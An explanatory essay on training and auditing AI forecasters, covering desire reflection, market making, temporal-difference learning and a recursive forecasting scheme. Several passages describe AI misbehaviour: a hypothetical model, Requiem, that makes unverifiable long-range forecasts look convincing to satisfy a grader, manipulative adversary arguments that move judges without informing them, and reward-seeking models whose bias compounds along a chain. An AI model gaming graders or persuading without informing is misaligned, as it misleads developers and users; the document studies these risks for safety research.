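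If the standard changes from $G$ to $G'$, the later judgement is an expectation of $G'$, and it need not agree with the earlier one. Suppose a developer retrains the model to give less weight to fairness, and its rating of the charge rises. The two ratings use different standards, so the rise does not show that the earlier rating was a poor forecast.

This assumes that the model states a belief about how good the charge is. Philosophers dispute whether a desire can also be treated as an expectation of goodness. Many think David Lewis showed that this idea conflicts with Bayesian decision theory, but *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) argues that his proof used a condition inconsistent with the version of the theory he assumed.

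Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, proposed a rule for desires directly. His principle of *Desire Reflection* requires the present desirability of $X$ to equal its expected later desirability:

$$\mathrm{Des}_{t_1}(X) = \mathbb{E}_{t_1}[\mathrm{Des}_{t_2}(X)]$$

The principle allows tastes to change. You can prefer bananas today and know that you will prefer oranges tomorrow. But it rules out wanting a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that tomorrow morning you will want an orange for that same lunch. As with forecasts, the requirement applies only when both judgements are about the same thing.

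Arntzenius supports the principle with an argument similar to a Dutch book. By default, a stand outside your door gives you orange juice every morning. Today you would pay 10 cents to get coffee instead the day after tomorrow, but you know that tomorrow you will prefer juice again and pay 10 cents to switch back. You end up with the same juice but 20 cents poorer. Arntzenius admits that you could foresee this and refuse the first trade, but he still finds such predictable reversals worrying.

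He relies only on a weaker principle, that new evidence alone should not predictably change desirability. He argues that if a friend who started with your beliefs and shares your values learned something you didn't know, and could only tell you what to do, you should follow the advice. Your later self is like this friend if it has learned more and its values are the same as yours. The argument doesn't apply to a friend whose values differ from yours.

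Even this weaker principle has a consequence that some decision theorists reject. Mary can take box A alone or boxes A and B together. Box B contains \$1. Box A contains \$10 if a predictor, who is right 90% of the time, predicted that she would take only box A, and is empty otherwise. Under *evidential decision theory*, she treats her choice as evidence about what box A contains, so she values box A alone at \$9 and both boxes at \$2. But once she sees the contents, taking both is worth \$1 more whatever she sees. So her ranking will predictably reverse, although her values stay the same. Arntzenius concludes that evidential decision theory is at fault. Under *causal decision theory*, she considers only what her act brings about, so she prefers both boxes from the start.

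*Desire Reflection*, a reply to Arntzenius, offers a proof that the rule for beliefs implies a rule for desires, under which an act's present desirability is $x$, supposing that its later desirability will be $x$. This doesn't remove Mary's reversal, because Arntzenius's rule concerns the average over what she might see, without supposing that she makes either choice. Joyce, in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, goes further and denies that choosing something you know you will regret is always irrational.

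Mary's case is a reason for auditors to word questions carefully. If an auditor asks how welcome it would be to learn that a city had adopted a congestion charge, a model may give a low rating because the news suggests that the city has terrible traffic. The auditor should instead ask how good the effects of adopting the charge would be.

### "I'll be glad I did it"

Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, argues that a later preference can be reasonable and well informed without being a guide to what one should want now. In one example, a fourteen-year-old is considering having a child. She knows that if she does, she will love the child and reasonably be glad it exists. It doesn't follow that she should conceive now, and Harman thinks she should wait until she is better prepared to be a mother.

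The later preference depends on an attachment that doesn't exist yet. Harman takes this as a counterexample to a principle she calls *Reflection for Desires*, which says that you should now prefer whatever you can reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference for later, provided you won't then be in a worse position to know or evaluate things. She thinks the corresponding principle for beliefs could still be true, because beliefs always aim at the truth, which doesn't change, while reasonable preferences can change with whom we love.

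Harman's other main case concerns parents who decline a cochlear implant for their deaf baby and later love the deaf adult their child has become. This case is more controversial because she assumes that hearing would have been better for the child. To refute the principle, however, she needs only the weaker claim that the parents are not required to prefer declining the implant.

In many such cases, a person will be glad whichever option they choose. If the girl waits, she will love the child she has in her twenties and be glad she waited. Greater gladness doesn't show that a choice is better, either. Harman imagines a mother of four who can barely make ends meet. A fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off, but she would be gladder to have had that child than to have acted prudently.

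Harman accepts some reasoning of this kind. If she stays in to work on a paper instead of going to a film, she will be glad tomorrow that she did. This is a good reason to stay in, since she will be glad precisely because working was better. The reasoning fails if the later gladness is unreasonable, rests on misleading evidence, or comes from an attachment or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.

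Harman points out that her cases don't directly refute Arntzenius's wider maxim that one should avoid choices one will foreseeably regret, because the people in them don't regret what they did. The young mother can be glad that she didn't wait and still believe, as she did before, that waiting would have been better. An auditor who asks a model which option is better by a stated standard therefore avoids much of the problem with asking which outcome it prefers.

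### Predicting what a person will come to believe

AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, in *AI safety via market making* (2020), proposed training a model to predict a person's later judgement. For a yes-or-no question, the procedure is:

1. A predictor model estimates the probability that the person will give to "yes" at the end.
2. A second model, the adversary, writes an argument meant to move the person as far as possible from that prediction.
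3. The predictor sees the argument and predicts again. The two models repeat these steps until the predictions settle.
4. The person reads all the arguments and states a final probability, which serves as the training target for every prediction along the way.

After training, the developer discards the adversary and uses the predictor. Suppose people first give a 40% probability that the congestion charge is good, one argument raises this to 70%, a counterargument lowers it to 55%, and no further argument changes it. A well-trained predictor should output 55% before anyone has made an argument. The name comes from a comparison with a prediction market. If the price is stable even though traders can change people's minds and profit from doing so, it should already reflect every argument they could make.

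The procedure applies the reflection principle to another person's later opinion. It requires both models to optimise only for the current step, since an adversary that planned ahead could release its information in tiny pieces to earn more reward. Hubinger also proposes letting the adversary question earlier versions of itself, so that it can expose their lies in a later round.

The main objection is that a person whose mind has stopped changing may still be wrong. In the comments on the post, one commenter imagines a first argument that manipulates the person into giving an extreme answer and ignoring everything that follows, so the predictions settle immediately. Another describes a person estimating the sum of 100 numbers. The adversary says that it picked two at random, 20 and 30, so the sum should be about 2,500. In fact it chose two of the largest numbers, and the sum is about 1,000.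 Hubinger replies that the adversary has no lasting incentive to use such an argument if a later one can undo its effect. But he concedes that some bad arguments may convince people more than any good argument, even after they have heard every reply.

Checking the martingale property can't detect persuasion that moves judges without informing them. Suppose a persuader can move any judge from 50% to 80% in favour of whichever side it argues for. If a coin toss decides the side, the later judgements still average 50%, so the property holds even though the judges have learned nothing about the policy. If the persuader always argues in favour, a trained predictor will predict 80% from the start and have no need to revise its forecast.

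*From Competition to Coordination* (2025) proposes market making among language-model agents as an alternative to debate, and suggests that agents without access to past information would avoid long-term scheming and manipulation. This may prevent a plan spread over many rounds, but it would not prevent a manipulative first argument, which takes only one round.

The judgement may also take too long to settle. A commenter asks what the predictor would have said in 1690 about liberal democracy, which people still argue about today. If the procedure stopped after a fixed number of rounds, the answer might reflect little more than the person's background. Hubinger would instead continue until the predictions settle, but he says he can't predict how the model would handle a question that takes longer to settle than any in its training.

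### What an auditor would have to check

An auditor would have to establish that the earlier and later judgements answer the same question by the same standard before treating a gap between them as an error. Ratings such as "7 out of 10" make this difficult because the judge may come to use the scale differently. Having the judge rate a few reference policies on both dates helps, since a general shift in its use of the scale would change those ratings too.

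The auditor would also have to show that whatever arrived between the two dates was informative. The auditor could test this on questions with known answers by having a persuader argue for the right answer in half of the cases and the wrong one in the other half. If judges move 20 points toward the persuader's side in both halves, the arguments are persuasive but not informative. Good results on factual questions don't guarantee good results on moral ones, which have no answer key.

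If the judgement follows a choice, the auditor should check whether the judge would have approved of the other option just as much after choosing it. The auditor can easily test this with a language model by giving one copy a history in which the city adopted the charge and another copy a history in which it didn't. If each copy approves of what its city did, the approval is weak evidence about which decision was better.

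The hardest condition to check is that the judge's values have stayed the same. An auditor can describe imaginary cities in full, including traffic, pollution and who pays, and ask for a judgement of each on both dates. The judge has no more facts to learn about these cities, so a changed answer suggests a changed standard. But a judge that was uncertain about a moral question could also change its answer because it heard a good argument about fairness, and the martingale property would still apply. The auditor can't distinguish this from a mere change of preference using the ratings alone. The same difficulty affects the r/ChangeMyView opinions discussed earlier, where longer reasoning made models more confident in the view they already leaned toward.

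## How can later forecasts train earlier ones?

A developer can also use a model's later forecasts as training targets for its earlier ones, so that the model learns to make today the forecast it would otherwise have made next month. Machine-learning researchers call this *bootstrapping*, because the model learns from its own estimates instead of from outcomes.

The best-known form is *temporal-difference learning*, which moves each forecast toward the next one and the final forecast toward the outcome. Arthur Samuel's checkers program used a version of it in 1959, and Sutton's *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (1988) gave it a general theory. Sutton's example is a forecaster who gives a daily probability of rain on Saturday. If Monday's forecast is 50% and Tuesday's is 75%, the method raises the forecasts for days like Monday right away. Conventional training waits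 until Saturday and then raises or lowers them depending on whether it rained. *Temporal-Difference Networks* (2015) describes the idea as "learning a guess from a guess" and notes that it works whenever someone makes several predictions of the same event.

### The update

In its simplest form, the rule is

$$F_t \leftarrow F_t + \alpha\,(F_{t+1} - F_t),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, between 0 and 1. For the last forecast, the outcome $Y$ takes the place of $F_{t+1}$.

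Suppose a model gives an event 50%, 60% and 80% on three dates, and then the event happens. With a step size of 0.5, each forecast moves halfway to the one after it. Each pass starts from the numbers that the previous pass produced:

| | First date | Second date | Third date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecasts | 50% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| After one pass | 55% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
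| After two passes | 62.5% | 80% | 95% | 100% |

The outcome has not yet affected the first forecast. If the event had not happened, the third forecast would have fallen to 40% and then 20%, but the first would still have risen to 55% and then 62.5%. The outcome first affects it on the third pass, when it moves to 71.25% if the event happened and 58.75% if it didn't. Sutton recognizes that this is slow and suggests working backward from the last forecast when the whole record is available. The third forecast then moves to 90%, the second moves halfway from 60% to 90%, reaching 75%, and the first moves halfway from 50% to 75%, reaching 62.5% in a single pass.

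With enough passes over this one question, all three forecasts would approach 100%, and the model would simply have memorized the answer. In real training, the developer adjusts the model's weights, which also determine its forecasts for other questions:

$$\Delta w = \alpha\,(F_{t+1} - F_t)\,\nabla_w F_t$$

The last factor measures how much each weight affects the earlier forecast. Over many similar questions, some later forecasts will be higher and some lower, and the earlier forecast settles near their average. The algebra resembles the proof that the Brier score is proper. If the model states $q$ today and the later forecast is $F_1$, the expected squared gap is

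$$\mathbb{E}\big[(q - F_1)^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(F_1) + \big(q - \mathbb{E}[F_1]\big)^2,$$

which is smallest when $q$ equals the expected later forecast. The training therefore pushes the model toward the martingale property.

A developer doesn't have to choose between the next forecast and the outcome. Sutton's *TD(λ)* methods mix them, using a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. In the example with three dates, this amounts to training the first forecast toward

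$$(1-\lambda)F_1 + (1-\lambda)\lambda F_2 + \lambda^2 Y.$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the target is the next forecast, 60%, and at $\lambda = 1$ it is the outcome, 100%. At $\lambda = 0.5$ it is 75%.

### Why only the earlier forecast moves

The later forecast normally uses more information than the earlier one. Moving the later forecast toward the earlier one would close the gap between them just as well, but it would discard some of that information.

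Adjusting the later forecast to match the earlier one can make it less accurate. In the election example, a poll should move a 60% forecast to either 80% or 40%. Suppose a developer penalizes the squared gap between the two forecasts and adjusts both of them, while also training the later forecast on outcomes with equal weight. The later forecast then settles halfway between today's 60% and the share of candidates who actually win after such a poll, which is 70% after a good poll and 50% after a bad one. These still average 60%, so the model passes the check between today and tomorrow. But the candidates it puts at 70% win 80% of the time, and its expected Brier score after the poll is 0.21 instead of 0.20. Without any training on outcomes, the penalty would be smallest if the model ignored the poll.

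Training software avoids this by treating the later forecast as a fixed number. This only partly works for a language model, because the same weights produce both forecasts, and a change meant for one can shift the other. Developers therefore often take the targets from a second copy of the model that changes slowly. Sutton also warns against changing the weights between the two forecasts and then treating the whole difference as a response to news. Computing both forecasts with the same weights avoids this error.

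### A less noisy target

A later forecast can be a less noisy training target than the eventual outcome, because a single outcome contains a lot of luck. If the right forecast today is 50%, the outcome will be either 0 or 1, with a variance of $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. If the next forecast will be about 20 points higher or lower, its variance is only $0.2^2 = 0.04$.

For 100 unrelated questions of this kind, the average outcome has a standard error of 5 points, and the average next forecast has one of 2 points. A developer would need 625 outcomes to match the precision of those 100 forecasts. The variance of a single outcome is 0.21 higher than that of a single next forecast because the outcome also depends on what happens after the later date, when the forecast is 70% or 30% and the event is still uncertain. The next forecast is also available sooner, which matters more the further away the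 outcome is.

Sutton illustrates the gain with a board game. Long experience has shown that a certain position loses 90% of the time. In one game, a player reaches a new position, moves from there into the bad one, and then happens to win. Training on the outcome treats the new position as a winning one. Temporal-difference learning rates it as a likely loss, which is more sensible because it led to a position that usually loses.

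Sutton compared the methods in a small experiment on random walks. A counter started on the middle square of a row of five and moved left or right with equal probability until it left the row. The task was to estimate, for each square, the probability of leaving on the right. The correct answers are 1/6, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 5/6. Each method learned from ten walks, and Sutton repeated the experiment with 100 sets of ten. When each method trained repeatedly on its ten walks until its estimates stopped changing, $\lambda = 0$ gave the best estimates and $\lambda = 1$, which is ordinary training on outcomes, gave the worst. With a single pass through the walks, a value near 0.3 did best and $\lambda = 1$ again did worst. The value $\lambda = 0$ was no longer best partly because it carries information back slowly.

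Outcome training fits the ten walks more closely, but it also fits the chance variation in them. Sutton proves that, with repeated passes over the data, the $\lambda = 0$ method converges to the estimates that would be exactly right if each move's true probability equaled its frequency in the data. The method can therefore combine evidence from walks that start differently and later cross the same square.

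The proof requires the current square to contain everything relevant to what happens next. Sutton shows how the method can fail without this. Suppose players usually lose from the bad position but always win if they reached it from the new position. Temporal-difference learning will still tend to rate the new position as bad, because the rating of the bad position ignores how the player got there. A language model would have the same problem if its later prompt left out an early article that still mattered.

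### Errors in the later forecast

If the later forecasts are wrong on average, training teaches the earlier forecasts the same error. Suppose a model overestimates a company's chance of bankruptcy by ten percentage points whenever it reads several worrying articles, and nearly all the companies it forecasts attract such articles. The model then learns to overestimate by about ten points before the articles appear.

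Errors in later forecasts are dangerous when they favour one side across many questions. Errors in both directions do less harm. If a model overreacts to polls and forecasts 90% or 30% where it should forecast 80% or 40%, the average is still 60%, so today's forecast is trained toward the right number. Elicitation noise also averages out if it is independent and doesn't favour one direction.

The choice of target is therefore a trade-off between bias and variance. With $n$ comparable, unrelated questions, the expected squared error of the average target is $b^2 + v/n$, where $b$ is the target's bias and $v$ its variance. For a next forecast that is ten points too high, this is $0.01 + 0.04/n$, while for outcomes it is $0.25/n$. The next forecast is the better target with fewer than 21 questions, and outcomes are better with more. If the bias is only two points, the threshold rises to 525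 questions. Later forecasts are most useful when outcomes are scarce, provided the forecasts are already fairly good.

Full temporal-difference learning eventually corrects such errors. Training on outcomes lowers the last forecast before resolution, the lowered forecast becomes the target for the one before it, and so on back to the first. This can happen within a single training run for events that resolve within weeks, but for the banana question the correction may not begin until the 2030s.

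### The outcome anchor

The link between the last forecast and the outcome is the *outcome anchor*. Let $\mathbb{E}_t$ be the average given the information available at date $t$, and let the question resolve at date $T$. The equations that training tries to satisfy are

$$F_t = \mathbb{E}_t[F_{t+1}] \quad \text{for } t = 0, \ldots, T-1, \qquad \text{with } F_T = Y.$$

These have exactly one solution. The last equation makes $F_{T-1}$ equal to $\mathbb{E}_{T-1}[Y]$, the right forecast given what was known at that date. The equation before it gives

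$$F_{T-2} = \mathbb{E}_{T-2}\big[\mathbb{E}_{T-1}[Y]\big] = \mathbb{E}_{T-2}[Y],$$

and the same step works all the way back to $F_0$.

Without the condition $F_T = Y$, a model that gives the same forecast for every question, such as 50% or 3%, satisfies all the remaining equations, because the average of a constant is that constant. If the forecasts $F_t$ are a solution, so are $0.25 + 0.5F_t$, which are half as far from 50%. More generally, $F_t = \mathbb{E}_t[Z]$ is a solution for any quantity $Z$ between 0 and 1 that becomes known by date $T$, such as whether it rains in Lisbon that day. These forecasts respond sensibly to news, but they are forecasts of $Z$ rather than $Y$.

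The result of unanchored training depends on the initial forecasts. If nothing adjusts the third forecast in the earlier example, forecasts of 50%, 60% and 80% become 55%, 70% and 80%, then 62.5%, 75% and 80%, and eventually 80% on all three dates, whether or not the event happens.

Samuel's checkers program adjusted its rating of each position toward its rating of a later one, but it never tied the final position to a win or a loss. Samuel knew that giving every position the same rating would satisfy this rule, so he included a fixed term for having more pieces than the opponent. According to Sutton, this made useless ratings less likely but couldn't rule them out, because the adjustable terms could cancel the fixed one. The program sometimes got worse during long sessions of self-play. Samuel found that resetting its largest weight to zero started it improving again, and thought this jolted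 the program out of a local optimum. Sutton suggests that the program may instead have drifted toward ratings that changed little from move to move and had little to do with winning.

The same need arises when a developer rewards a model for predicting its own next forecast: Arun, in *Recursive forecasting*, calls a final reward based on the real outcome essential. (Constant forecasts are also a problem for auditors, as a later section explains.)

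### Long chains

Even with an anchor, small errors can accumulate over a long chain. If each of 40 quarterly steps adds half a point of bias in the same direction, the first forecast will be 20 points off. Training can remove the errors only if it measures them accurately at each step, and half a point is hard to detect.

The clearest evidence on long horizons comes from simulated robots. *Temporal Difference Flows* (Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues, 2025) studies models that predict a robot's state at a random future time. A number $\gamma$ sets how far ahead they predict, with an effective horizon of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. During training, the target is the robot's real next state with probability $1-\gamma$, and otherwise a state that an older copy of the model generates. The older copy supplies 80% of the targets at an effective horizon of 5 steps and 99% at 100 steps.

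Farebrother and colleagues say that this reliance on the model's own predictions can make training unstable and increasingly inaccurate as the horizon grows, and that existing methods struggled beyond 20 to 50 steps. The model generates a state by gradually transforming random noise. A simpler method uses only the older copy's finished state as a training target, while theirs also uses the older copy's intermediate steps, which reduces random variation in the training signal. At 100 steps, this cut the squared error in estimates of future reward about tenfold on average across four simulated environments.

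So bootstrapping can work over longer horizons than earlier results suggested, but each step here is a fraction of a robot's movement. The researchers could run the robot for 1,000 steps to check the predictions, whereas nobody can run the world forward to check a forecast about 2035. *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (2026) points out that a developer who doesn't need to combine parts of different recorded runs can use the simpler method of sampling real future states from the records and training on them directly. However, real records are often too short for this.

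The training also needs several forecasts of the same event, so a daily forecast of rain a week ahead is not enough. In Sutton's solution, the forecaster also predicts rain six days ahead, five days ahead and so on, which gives a series of forecasts for each day. *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) develops a related design with separate predictions for each horizon. The forecast for ten steps ahead is trained on the one for nine, never on itself, which prevents its errors from feeding back into its own training. A language model that uses one set of weights for every horizon would get only part of this protection.

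### Training on outcomes alone

Recent work on language-model forecasting mostly trains models on outcomes. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained the language model Qwen3-32B on 5,120 yes-or-no questions generated from news articles. The model saw only articles published before the forecast date. A separate model with access to later news determined what had happened. The reward was another proper scoring rule, the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster had given to the actual outcome.

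The results on questions from after the training period were:

| | Brier score before training | Brier score after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 293 Metaculus questions | 0.247 | 0.179 | 0.218 | 0.104 |
| 500 generated questions | 0.243 | 0.198 | 0.173 | 0.060 |

Turtel and colleagues report a 27% improvement in their abstract, which is the result on Metaculus questions. The improvement on the generated questions was 19%. The trained model also beat an untrained Qwen3 model with seven times as many parameters, which scored 0.211 and 0.226. However, the original 32-billion-parameter model was hardly better than answering 50% to every question, so there was plenty of room for improvement. The questions also resolved within days or weeks.

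Turtel and colleagues acknowledge that outcomes give a noisy training signal. To reduce the noise, they had the model make four forecasts for each question and rewarded each one relative to the average of the four. This adjusts for some questions being harder than others, but it can't remove the luck in the outcome. If an event with a 20% chance happens, the highest of the four forecasts still gets the best reward.

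Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, also trained on outcomes, but with forecasts from several dates for each event. They used 1,028 events from Polymarket, which gave 3,965 event-date pairs. On each date, the model searched an archive of news published up to then, read articles, could run calculations, and gave its probabilities. The reward for each forecast was its Brier score against the event's eventual outcome.

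On the benchmark Forecast-Dojo, this training reduced the Brier score of GLM-4.5-Air from 0.731 to 0.626. Giving every answer the same probability scored 0.771. These scores can't be compared with the earlier ones, because many questions had more than two possible answers and this version of the Brier score sums the squared errors over all the answers.

A version that trained on only one date per event reached 0.668, so using several dates accounts for 0.042 of the total improvement of 0.105. The benefit of extra dates was largest for early forecasts:

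| Time until resolution | Further reduction in Brier score from training on several dates |
|---|---|
| More than 14 days | 0.072 |
| 7 to 14 days | 0.051 |
| 3 to 7 days | 0.035 |
| Less than 3 days | 0.017 |

Both versions used the same amount of compute per training step, but one trained on almost four times as many different situations. The experiment doesn't show whether four times as many events, with one date each, would have worked as well. They might have worked better, since 3,965 forecasts of 1,028 events depend on only 1,028 outcomes. If an unlikely event happens, the training rewards higher forecasts on all of its dates, whereas a target taken from the next forecast would be less affected by that chance outcome.

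In another version of AlphaBet, the model kept a notebook from one date to the next. It scored 0.630, slightly worse than the version without a notebook. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because they rewarded the model for each date separately, so it earned no credit for writing a note in January that improved its forecast in March. They leave assigning credit across dates to future work.

Outcome training can also distort probabilities if the developer scales the rewards carelessly. The standard form of the algorithm used in both studies divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, but both studies left this step out. Ye and colleagues prove that the division generally changes which probability the training favours. Suppose an event has an 80% chance and the model's forecasts cluster around 80%. Their rewards vary about four times as much when the event doesn't happen as when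 it does. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives too little weight to the cases where it doesn't happen. For large groups, Ye and colleagues' formula implies that the training pulls the forecasts toward 94%. In their tests, the division worsened the probabilities without significantly changing how often the model's top answer was right.

In a third approach, Chai and colleagues trained their research agent by rewarding the quality of its research and reasoning, without using outcomes or later forecasts. This allows training on questions that are still open, but the rewards are only as good as the standards used to judge the reasoning.

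### Experiments with language models

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains a language model's earlier forecasts of world events on its own later ones. Kim and colleagues came close when they trained early probabilities to match later ones, but they used quiz questions, and no news arrived between the earlier and later answers.

The closest experiments with new information involve robots. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) uses the method to train predictions of whether a robot will complete its task when it is controlled by a model that turns images and instructions into movements. Each attempt ends in a recorded success or failure, so the last prediction can be trained on the actual result. The paper reports better results than SAFE, an existing failure detector, even when both used the same information from the model. *Calibrating World Action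 Models* (2026) also trains a robot model's estimates of its own success, using a TD(λ) mixture of later estimates and the final result. According to its theoretical analysis, the mixture leads to the true probability of success for any $\lambda$ from 0 to 1, if the current observation and action contain everything relevant from the past.

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), a language model agent states its confidence at every step of a task. Each statement should match the probability that the whole task will succeed, and its label is the task's final outcome. Since these statements all forecast the same event, a developer could also use each one as a label for the one before it.

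Another method is *self-distillation*, in which one copy of a model teaches another. In *Learning from the Future* (2026), a study of systems that recommend products or media, the teacher and student have the same weights, but the teacher also receives data on what the user did later. The method passes on only the part of the teacher's advantage that the student could have reached. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) uses hindsight to teach a model what it could have anticipated before acting. Neither study involves forecasting world events.

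The same design would work for forecasts, with a teacher that has read the news up to June and a student that has read it only up to March. If the student learns only the teacher's probabilities, the surprises between March and June average out over many questions, as in temporal-difference learning. Training the student to copy the teacher's written reasoning is riskier, because it could learn to invent news from explanations that cite May articles it hasn't read.

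*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024) proposed a similar method that uses two models. A model with more recent training data would write questions whose answers it knows but an older model doesn't, and the older model would learn from them. But the newer model would be supplying outcomes rather than forecasts.

AlphaBet's training questions would suit a direct test, because the model already forecasts each event on several dates. A developer could train one copy to predict outcomes, a second to predict its own next forecast, with the outcome as the target for the last one, and a third on a mixture of the two. The test should compare the Brier scores of their first forecasts on new questions, rather than their consistency.

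## Can a chain of short forecasts yield an honest long-term one?

The methods in the previous section teach a model to forecast better, but a model may already be able to make good long-term forecasts and have no incentive to do so. In April 2026, Arun proposed *recursive forecasting* to address this on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. The model predicts its own next forecast, and once it makes that forecast, the developer rewards it based on how close the prediction was. The developer uses the actual outcome to reward only the last forecast. Arun credits most of the ideas to a colleague named Alex. He reports no experiment, and nobody else appears to have published one.

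### A model that works for early rewards

In training, a *reward* is a number that makes the behaviour it follows more likely. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* calls an AI a *fitness-seeker* if it is motivated to do well in training and evaluations, for instance by getting a high reward on its current task. A *myopic* fitness-seeker cares only about rewards that come soon. Nobody knows how common such models will be. In *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode*, Anders thinks the most likely kind of reward-seeker in the near future is one that seeks reward only within the current task, but says this isn't obvious.

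Arun illustrates the problem with an imaginary model called Requiem. In August 2032, its forecasts one or two weeks ahead are excellent, and its one-month forecasts beat those of the best humans. When someone asks about the presidential election in November, it writes a more polished answer than usual, but its predictions soon turn out to be wrong, even on intermediate questions that Requiem should have got right. During training, the developer could check only the forecasts that resolved within about a month. A second model graded the longer ones immediately, so Requiem learned to make them look convincing.

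Some developers already train forecasters in a similar way. According to *OracleProto* (2026), the makers of a system called Echo reward its forecasting process on questions that have not resolved. Chai and colleagues argue for rewarding good reasoning because outcomes arrive late and can reward a lucky guess. That is true, but a model that optimizes only for reward would aim to satisfy the grader. Other developers keep real outcomes and shorten the questions. Each day, the system in *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) uses 125 news websites to write questions that resolve the next day. Its rewards depend on accuracy, but they give a myopic model no incentive to be accurate about events three months away.

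Promising a reward when the event resolves can make forecasts less honest if the forecaster values early payments more than late ones. Hoga and Lehmann (2026) studied such forecasters in *Time preference effects in forecasting*. Suppose Alice has won the first game of a best-of-three match and the other games are toss-ups, so she has a 75% chance of winning the match. She could win it in the second game but could lose it only in the third. If a forecaster values a payment after the second game twice as much as one after the third, the best answer under the Brier score is 83%, according to Hoga and Lehmann's formula. A forecaster who cared only about payments after the second game would say 100%, because the match can end that early only if Alice wins.

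Hoga and Lehmann also examined the records of 202 people on Metaculus, which scores forecasts soon after a question resolves. When these people said 25%, the event happened 23.2% of the time if it had a scheduled date, but only 17.1% of the time if it could happen at any point before a deadline. The gap remained after adjusting for topic and differences between forecasters. Impatience would explain it, but so would forgetting to lower a forecast as the deadline approaches. Recursive forecasting avoids the incentive to overstate the chance of early events, provided the developer gives rewards on fixed dates, regardless of what has happened by then.

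### From August to November

For the election on 7 November, the chain has three links. The questions below follow Arun's example, with invented answers:

| Date | Question to the model | Answer | Compared with | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | What will you forecast on 7 September about your forecast of 7 October? | 58% | September's answer, 63% | 0.0025 |
| 7 September | What will you forecast on 7 October about the election? | 63% | October's answer, 55% | 0.0064 |
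| 7 October | How likely is the candidate to win? | 55% | The outcome, 100% | 0.2025 |

The model earns a larger reward for a smaller gap. The developer has a three-month forecast on 7 August and can always reward the model within a month. Temporal-difference learning uses the same comparisons, but Arun hopes this scheme will work even before any training, because the developer explains the rewards to the model and it can work out how to earn them.

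If the developer penalizes the squared gap, the best answer is the average of the possible later forecasts. Penalizing the absolute gap would make their median the best answer instead. For an event with a 30% chance, the best final answer would then be 0%, and if the chance had stayed below 50% throughout, the best earlier answers would also be 0%.

### Why honesty should pay

The argument works backward from the election. On 7 October the outcome determines the reward, so the model does best to state its true probability. On 7 September it does best to state the average forecast it expects to make in October. If the October forecast will be honest, then by the martingale property that average equals the model's current probability that the candidate wins. The same reasoning applies in August, with September in place of October.

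At each link, an honest forecast therefore earns the most reward only if the model expects the next forecast to be honest too. If the September model expects the October forecast to be five points too high, it earns the most by adding five points to its own. Arun replies that the October model would avoid that mistake because it would lose reward by making it. This assumes that the October model is at least as good as the September model at spotting the mistake.

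The argument also needs the outcome anchor, and the model must believe it will receive the rewards. If it thinks the question is just an evaluation, it may tailor its answer to whatever grader it imagines. Redwood Research suggests that developers reserve a section of the prompt for honest descriptions of the reward. It warns that AIs that can learn during use would probably discover any lies and stop believing later promises.

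The August model must believe in its own reward, and it must also expect the September model to believe in the scheme and to expect the same of the October model. For the banana question, monthly links starting in October 2026 would require 99 rewards, most of them for models that don't exist yet.

A commenter on *Higher-order forecasts*, an essay about forecasting platforms, suggested a similar chain for human forecasts on questions that resolve in 2050, with each year's forecast predicting the next year's. Someone replied that ordinary markets should already work this way, because a trader who expects the price to rise next week will buy now and sell then.

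Laboratory markets suggest that people find such chains difficult. Hirota and Sunder (2005), in *Price Bubbles sans Dividend Anchors*, concluded that short horizons make it hard for investors to reason backward from an asset's final value, which contributes to price bubbles. Hirota, Huber and colleagues, in *Speculation and Price Indeterminacy in Financial Markets*, found that when only speculators were trading, prices strayed further from an asset's underlying value the more times the asset still had to change hands before maturity. Copies of one model may predict each other better than strangers do, but these experiments are a reason to test short chains before relying on long ones.

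### How a small bias grows

If the model is bad at predicting elections, its October forecast is poor, and the earlier forecasts inherit those errors without adding to them. A fixed incentive to lean upward is more dangerous because it affects every forecast in the chain. In Arun's example, every copy of the model prefers optimistic answers and knows that the others do too. Each copy then expects the next forecast to be too high, includes that excess in its own answer and adds a little more.

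To see how fast this grows, let $\mu$ be the average forecast the model expects at the next date. Let $b$ be the value it places on raising its answer from 0% to 100%, in the same units as the reward. Under the Brier score, it chooses $p$ to maximize

$$-(p-\mu)^2 + b\,p,$$

leaving out a term that $p$ doesn't affect. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$p = \mu + \frac{b}{2}.$$

Each link adds $b/2$ to the forecast, so after $n$ links the forecast is $nb/2$ too high, until it reaches 100%. With $b = 0.04$, each link adds two percentage points, and the August forecast for the election is six points too high.

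Under the log score, the model maximizes

$$\mu \ln p + (1-\mu)\ln(1-p) + b\,p,$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$p - \mu = b\,p(1-p).$$

The amount added now depends on the forecast. While $p$ is small, $1-p$ is close to 1, so each link multiplies the forecast by about $1/(1-b)$, and the forecast grows exponentially. The growth slows as the forecast approaches 100%.

"Exponential" sounds worse than "the same amount each time", but for unlikely events the log score can do much less harm. The table uses $b = 0.04$ for the Brier score and $b = 0.08$ for the log score, so that both add about two points per link when the forecast is near 50%:

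| True probability | Links | First forecast, Brier score | First forecast, log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12 | 25% | 2.7% |
| 1% | 24 | 49% | 6.9% |
| 50% | 12 | 74% | 72% |
| 50% | 24 | 98% | 87% |

However, Mantic, a company that builds AI forecasters, reports in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* that training was more stable with the Brier score than with the log score, possibly because a single Brier score can't be extremely bad.

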